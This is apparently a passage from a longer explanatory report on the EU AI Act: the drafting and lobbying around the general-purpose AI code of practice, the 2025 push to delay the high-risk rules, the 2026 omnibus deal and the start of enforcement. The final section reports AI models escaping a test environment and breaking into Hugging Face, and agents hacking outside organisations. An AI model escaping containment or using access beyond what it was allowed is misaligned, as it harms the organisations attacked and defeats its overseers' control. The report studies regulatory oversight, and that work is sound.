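The chairs wrote the drafts and the other participants commented on them. A first draft appeared in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. Participants discussed the first draft in meetings, voted in interactive polls and sent in 354 written comments. The MEPs had won access for other groups, but providers had more because they also had separate workshops with the chairs.

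Outside experts disagreed about which risks the code should cover. Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, thought the first draft focused on remote hazards and overlooked more immediate harms. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for Future Intelligence in Cambridge found the second draft much better but wanted more assessment by outsiders.

### The third draft and the American letter

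The third draft moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy to a list that providers could choose to consider. Seven MEPs who had led work on the Act or negotiated it for their groups protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported their objection that assessing these risks was "suddenly entirely voluntary".

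The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) makes a legal argument as well as a political one. It points out that the Act's aims include protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it cites settled case law that reserves the essential rules of a subject for legislators. On this view, the experts drafting a code may explain how to assess a systemic risk, but they can't decide that a kind of risk named in the law is optional. The argument is weakest where the Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities, because discrimination by a model, for example, may come from the way a customer uses it rather than from those capabilities.

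Twelve European digital associations also criticised the same draft, calling it an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and complaining about its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

In April the US government joined in when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, saying they shouldn't adopt the code in its current form. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported the letter for MLex on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported it for Bloomberg in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* credits Bloomberg with revealing the letter. The Commission confirmed receiving it, according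 to Euronews (2025).

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* that a detailed US government commentary asked the Commission to pause the Act or, failing that, to make the code more flexible and less prescriptive, protect trade secrets better and keep the code closer to the law. The letter is therefore well documented, but the only evidence that Politico obtained the full text is Pieter Haeck's post. No other outlet has been found that credits Politico with it. It is also unclear whether the text appeared in Morning Tech or in another part of the Pro service.

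The Commission then missed its 2 May deadline. An official told Euronews (2025) that participants had asked for more time to comment. MLex's *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to align the code with guidelines it was still writing, and to win over the big AI companies while the US government was applying pressure. Both accounts may be true, since a longer consultation also gives the Commission more time to persuade the companies. In July the law firm Pinsent Masons cited a Politico report that the code might not apply until the end of 2025, but did not say which Politico publication had carried it.

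### What the final code asks

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the rules took effect. It has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form describing the model, including how it was trained and what it is meant for. The provider keeps the form up to date, gives the relevant parts to companies that build on the model and shows the rest to the AI Office on request.

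The copyright chapter has five measures. Providers adopt a copyright policy, collect only material they can lawfully access, and respect the signals website owners use to reserve their rights, such as instructions to web crawlers. They also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and give rights holders a way to complain.

The safety chapter is by far the longest. A provider first writes a framework explaining how it will find and handle systemic risks, and which levels of risk it will accept. For each model it then examines at least four dangers:

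- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

The provider tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable by the provider's own criteria. It sends the AI Office a report before releasing the model and reports serious incidents afterwards. Providers must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This was a partial concession to the seven MEPs, because providers had to look for such risks but could still conclude that any they found were not systemic.

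The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. The European Commission says that for companies that sign, it focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

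### Too weak or too strict

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl had accused large technology companies of weakening the code while the chairs were still writing it. Their investigation found that US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to the providers' workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Some 350 organisations from civil society, academia and European business had less access, and in the larger workshops their participation was often limited to voting for other people's questions with emojis. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunities, and Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered the model developers. Google and the campaign groups can both be right, because a company can be outnumbered in a plenary and still have more influence in a small workshop.

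Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society alleged that a few US companies had received exclusive access to the latest text in the last weeks of drafting. They argued that the Commission had come to measure success by the companies' signatures, so each company could demand changes by threatening not to sign (Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU’s Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* likewise said that the Commission was under pressure to prove that the Act did not hinder innovation, and that signatures from AI companies were the easiest proof.

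The drafts are better evidence than meeting lists. The third draft made it optional to assess risks to rights and democracy, and the final text only partly reversed this. A coalition of civil society groups and academics complained in July that the last version limited what providers must publish about managing risks, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). The code therefore became weaker in places, but it is less certain that companies were the cause, since the chairs also had to produce a code that a small AI Office could supervise.

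Industry compared the code with the law rather than with earlier drafts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, said the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, argued parts of it went far beyond the Act. His claim has some basis, because the Act leaves evaluation to the provider, whereas the code usually expects outsiders to take part.

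The code does state that it creates no new obligations, and a provider who dislikes it can choose another method. But Nemitz and Oueslati themselves stress that proving an alternative to be equally good takes extensive effort. In practice the AI Office will measure every provider against the code, so industry had reason to care about each extra line. The final code seems to have been weaker than its drafts but still stricter than the bare words of the law.

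According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the Parliament's group monitoring the Act, acknowledged the lobbying but thought the code had balanced the interests of industry and civil society. They urged every provider to sign it in full.

Most of the leading Western companies signed the code. By mid-September, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Transformer reported. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed, although Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a delay to the Act. Meta refused, as Kaplan had said in February that it would, five months before the text was final. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

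## The turn to delay and deregulation, 2025, and its outcome in 2026

While outside experts were still finishing the code of practice, the Commission began to consider postponing other parts of the AI Act. People in Brussels called the idea "stop the clock", which means passing a short law that changes only when an earlier law starts to apply. The EU used this method to delay its deforestation rules by a year in 2024 and parts of its sustainability reporting rules in 2025. The 2025 delay took less than seven weeks from proposal to publication, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025).

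The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were to start on 2 August 2025. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were to follow a year later. Duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys, were to start on 2 August 2027.

### Why the mood changed

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the EU's competitiveness that urged less regulation, particularly for technology companies. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* notes that the Commission that took office that December, unlike its predecessor, was committed to competitiveness and simpler rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It could drop that proposal because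 nobody had adopted it, but it needed the agreement of Parliament and the national governments to change the AI Act.

American objections grew after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", a remark quoted in DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application* (2025). The US sent its letter against the code of practice in April. DLA Piper expected the dispute to come up in trade talks, where the EU wanted to avoid higher tariffs.

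The most practical reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act states the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were to turn them into detailed specifications. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to decide for itself how to meet the duties and be ready to defend that choice. The standards were due in August 2025 but slipped well into 2026. Some of them covered areas with no established practice to draw on.

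### Who reported the delay, and when

In the earliest report found, *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application*, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote for MLex on 26 May 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause so that it could pass targeted amendments. Two days later, Sifted's *EU could pause AI Act rollout amid industry backlash* (2025) credited MLex with the story.

The idea of a delay became official on 6 June at a meeting of technology ministers in Luxembourg. Poland, which held the Council presidency, put it on the agenda. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that late standards and guidelines might justify "postponing some parts of the AI Act". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, reported that afternoon that Czechia wanted a two-year delay, Germany was open to an extension, and Spain warned against deregulation.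 PYMNTS's *Possible Delay in Implementing EU AI Act Now Formally on the Table* (2025) took Virkkunen's words from "Politico Europe". Politico also spoke to Dariusz Standerski, the Polish minister who chaired the meeting, who thought a delay could be reasonable but that it would be "in vain" to wait twelve months and do nothing. Ten days after the meeting, Gülen (2025), in *Why the EU’s landmark AI Act might not go as planned*, summarised another Politico story about the changed political climate. Neither Politico story can be traced to Morning Tech.

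Politico's biggest contribution was an interview with Virkkunen at the start of July. According to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), Virkkunen said the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending on whether the standards were ready. At a Commission press conference on 4 July, a reporter said Virkkunen had also told Politico that the standards would be finished the next month and that companies should then have a year to comply. The reporter pointed out that the standards were not expected until summer 2026. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that they "will be ready when they will be ready", according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). The sources credit the interview only to "Politico".

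At the same briefing Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period". IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* said this had "ended speculation" about a delay. But Regnier argued that the deadlines were law and the Commission had to enforce them, and the Commission could still propose a new law. The Politico interview gave readers a better idea of what was coming than the spokesman did.

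That week about 50 European business leaders, from companies including Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models. IAPP cites the *Financial Times* for some of the signatories, but the letter was public, so reporting it first meant little.

No decision on a pause came by the end of August, as MLex had warned on 6 August in Bertuzzi (2025), *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*. On 3 September, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*, blamed a late AI strategy for industry and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. A Commission official told MEPs on 22 September that there would be no overall moratorium, which left room for a partial one, according to Kroet (2025), *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press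 pause on AI Act*. Politico reported a possible grace period the same month, but no source found so far records what the story said or whether it ran in Morning Tech.

In November the *Financial Times* obtained a draft of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws, and interviewed an unnamed senior official about it, according to a 7 November report in Fortune (2025). PYMNTS reported that MLex also had details, including that the Commission had not made a final decision on the proposed grace periods. No evidence was found that Politico had the draft first. Writing in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* as late as 17 November, Uuk expected key parts of the Act to be delayed by a year.

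### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published the omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its AI part tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have a set period to comply, which was twelve months for AI in regulated products, according to Van Eecke and Eastwood's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025). Without that decision, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

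The longest possible delay was therefore 16 months for the listed uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and 12 months for AI in products such as lifts. The forecast of a one-year delay was right for products but four months too short for the listed uses, and it left out the link between the delay and the standards.

Providers of generative AI already on the market would get until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The proposal did not change the main duties and dates for general-purpose models, although the companies had asked in their letter for a pause on those too.

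The plan depended on Parliament and the governments agreeing before 2 August 2026. If they failed, the old date would apply. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that authorities could then in theory pursue companies for breaches that a later law might excuse retroactively.

### The arguments over delay

Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's digital minister, argued for a delay because companies had no proper standards or guidelines to follow. "If they can't comply, what's the point?" Olsen told Agence Europe in October 2025. Denmark held the Council presidency by then, and Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause, according to *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* (Stieffatre). The Commission had added to the problem by planning to explain how the Act fits with data protection, product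 safety and copyright law only around the third quarter of 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin, MLex reported in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Others thought the rules themselves were wrong. In September 2025 Draghi called for the high-risk phase to be suspended until its drawbacks were better understood. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, had come to doubt whether AI should be regulated as a technology at all. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which quotes both, gives the example of an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to each pupil and said it would soon be illegal in Europe. That is an exaggeration, because by the article's own account the Act would allow the software if it met the high-risk duties, and would ban only the feature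 that infers pupils' emotions. A delay helps companies that are waiting for a standard, but it would do little for this entrepreneur, whose objection to the duties themselves would remain in 2027.

Some businesses opposed reopening the law because they had already spent money preparing for it. Marianne Tordeux-Bitker of France Digitale, a lobby group for start-ups, told Sifted that companies had been adapting for over a year and that a pause "creates total uncertainty". Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the MEP Axel Voss, was sympathetic to an extra year but thought questioning whether the Act would be enforced at all was "really toxic" for smaller firms.

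The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, described a "vicious circle" of delay, in which governments put off naming their national authorities because they expected a pause. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs monitoring the Act, accepted a short delay but feared that a long one would make the law lose momentum. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory objected to any delay, saying the Commission was putting fundamental rights at risk "in favour of Big Tech's corporate interests".

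The late standards justified a limited delay to the high-risk duties, since small companies in particular would have struggled to comply without them. But the delay meant that people whose CVs, exams or loan applications are assessed by AI systems had to wait longer for the Act's protection. Late standards were never a strong reason to delay the rules for general-purpose models, because their providers had a finished code of practice by July 2025.

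### The failed talks and the deal

Parliament adopted its position in spring 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The position replaced the Commission's movable start with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies could then plan around known dates, but the standards might still be late.

Negotiators met in late April for what was supposed to be the last trilogue and left without a deal. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, Pieter Haeck reported for Politico that they had argued mainly about machinery and medical devices. Centre-right MEPs, backed by Germany, wanted such products to follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act, while centre-left MEPs and several governments opposed this. Germany's governing coalition was divided. Euractiv reported that the Social Democrats, Chancellor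 Friedrich Merz's coalition partners, had written to their MEPs the day before the talks, under the heading "VERY URGENT!", urging them to resist. The EU AI Act Newsletter credits Haeck's story to "POLITICO", so it cannot be traced to Morning Tech.

On 7 May negotiators overcame the obstacle Haeck had identified. After nine hours of talks, they agreed to take machinery out of the AI Act, as Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had asked, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). They kept Parliament's dates and banned AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. Providers of existing generative systems got until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-made content, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

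The centre-right did not get everything it wanted. Under the final text, the Commission can add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Medical devices, toys and lifts stay under the AI Act, but the Commission can limit how the Act applies where the laws on those products already contain similar requirements (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the law entered into force in late July, days before the old deadline.

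The European Consumer Organisation regretted the weaker Act, while the technology lobby CCIA wanted larger cuts. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only bought time. This assessment is fair for most high-risk uses, whose duties are postponed but largely unchanged, but less so for machinery, where the change is permanent.

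### How the 2025 reports held up

| Date in 2025 | Report or statement | Earliest outlet found | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Commission considers a pause | MLex | Correct; the proposal came six months later |
| 6 June | Virkkunen does not rule out delay | MLex the same day; Politico also quoted it | Correct for the high-risk rules |
| Early July | Decision due by the end of August | Politico | Missed by almost three months |
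| Early July | Companies ask for two years | Public letter | They got 12 to 16 months, and nothing for general-purpose models |
| September | Possible grace period | Politico, but no account of the story survives | Cannot be judged |
| 7 November | Draft omnibus | *Financial Times*; MLex also had details | Right that the Act would be softened |

MLex reported the plan before Politico did, and two other outlets credited it at the time. Politico did better at getting the people in charge to speak on the record, but the forecasts Virkkunen gave it were wrong about both the standards and the date of the decision. The errors were the commissioner's, since nobody suggested that Politico had misquoted the interview. Morning Tech may have carried some of these stories earlier for subscribers, but no public source shows it.

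### Enforcement from August 2026

The dates for general-purpose models did not change. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

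The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It had also finally appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National governments were further behind. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025, according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

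The first serious case came in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Luca Bertuzzi, who had moved again, from MLex to Euronews, wrote the story.

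It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Discussing Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain had argued that providers' duties apply throughout a model's life, including its training, and so give the AI Office a basis to act before release. But his argument depends on the provider planning to offer the model in the EU, and a company can test a model for months before deciding whether to do so.
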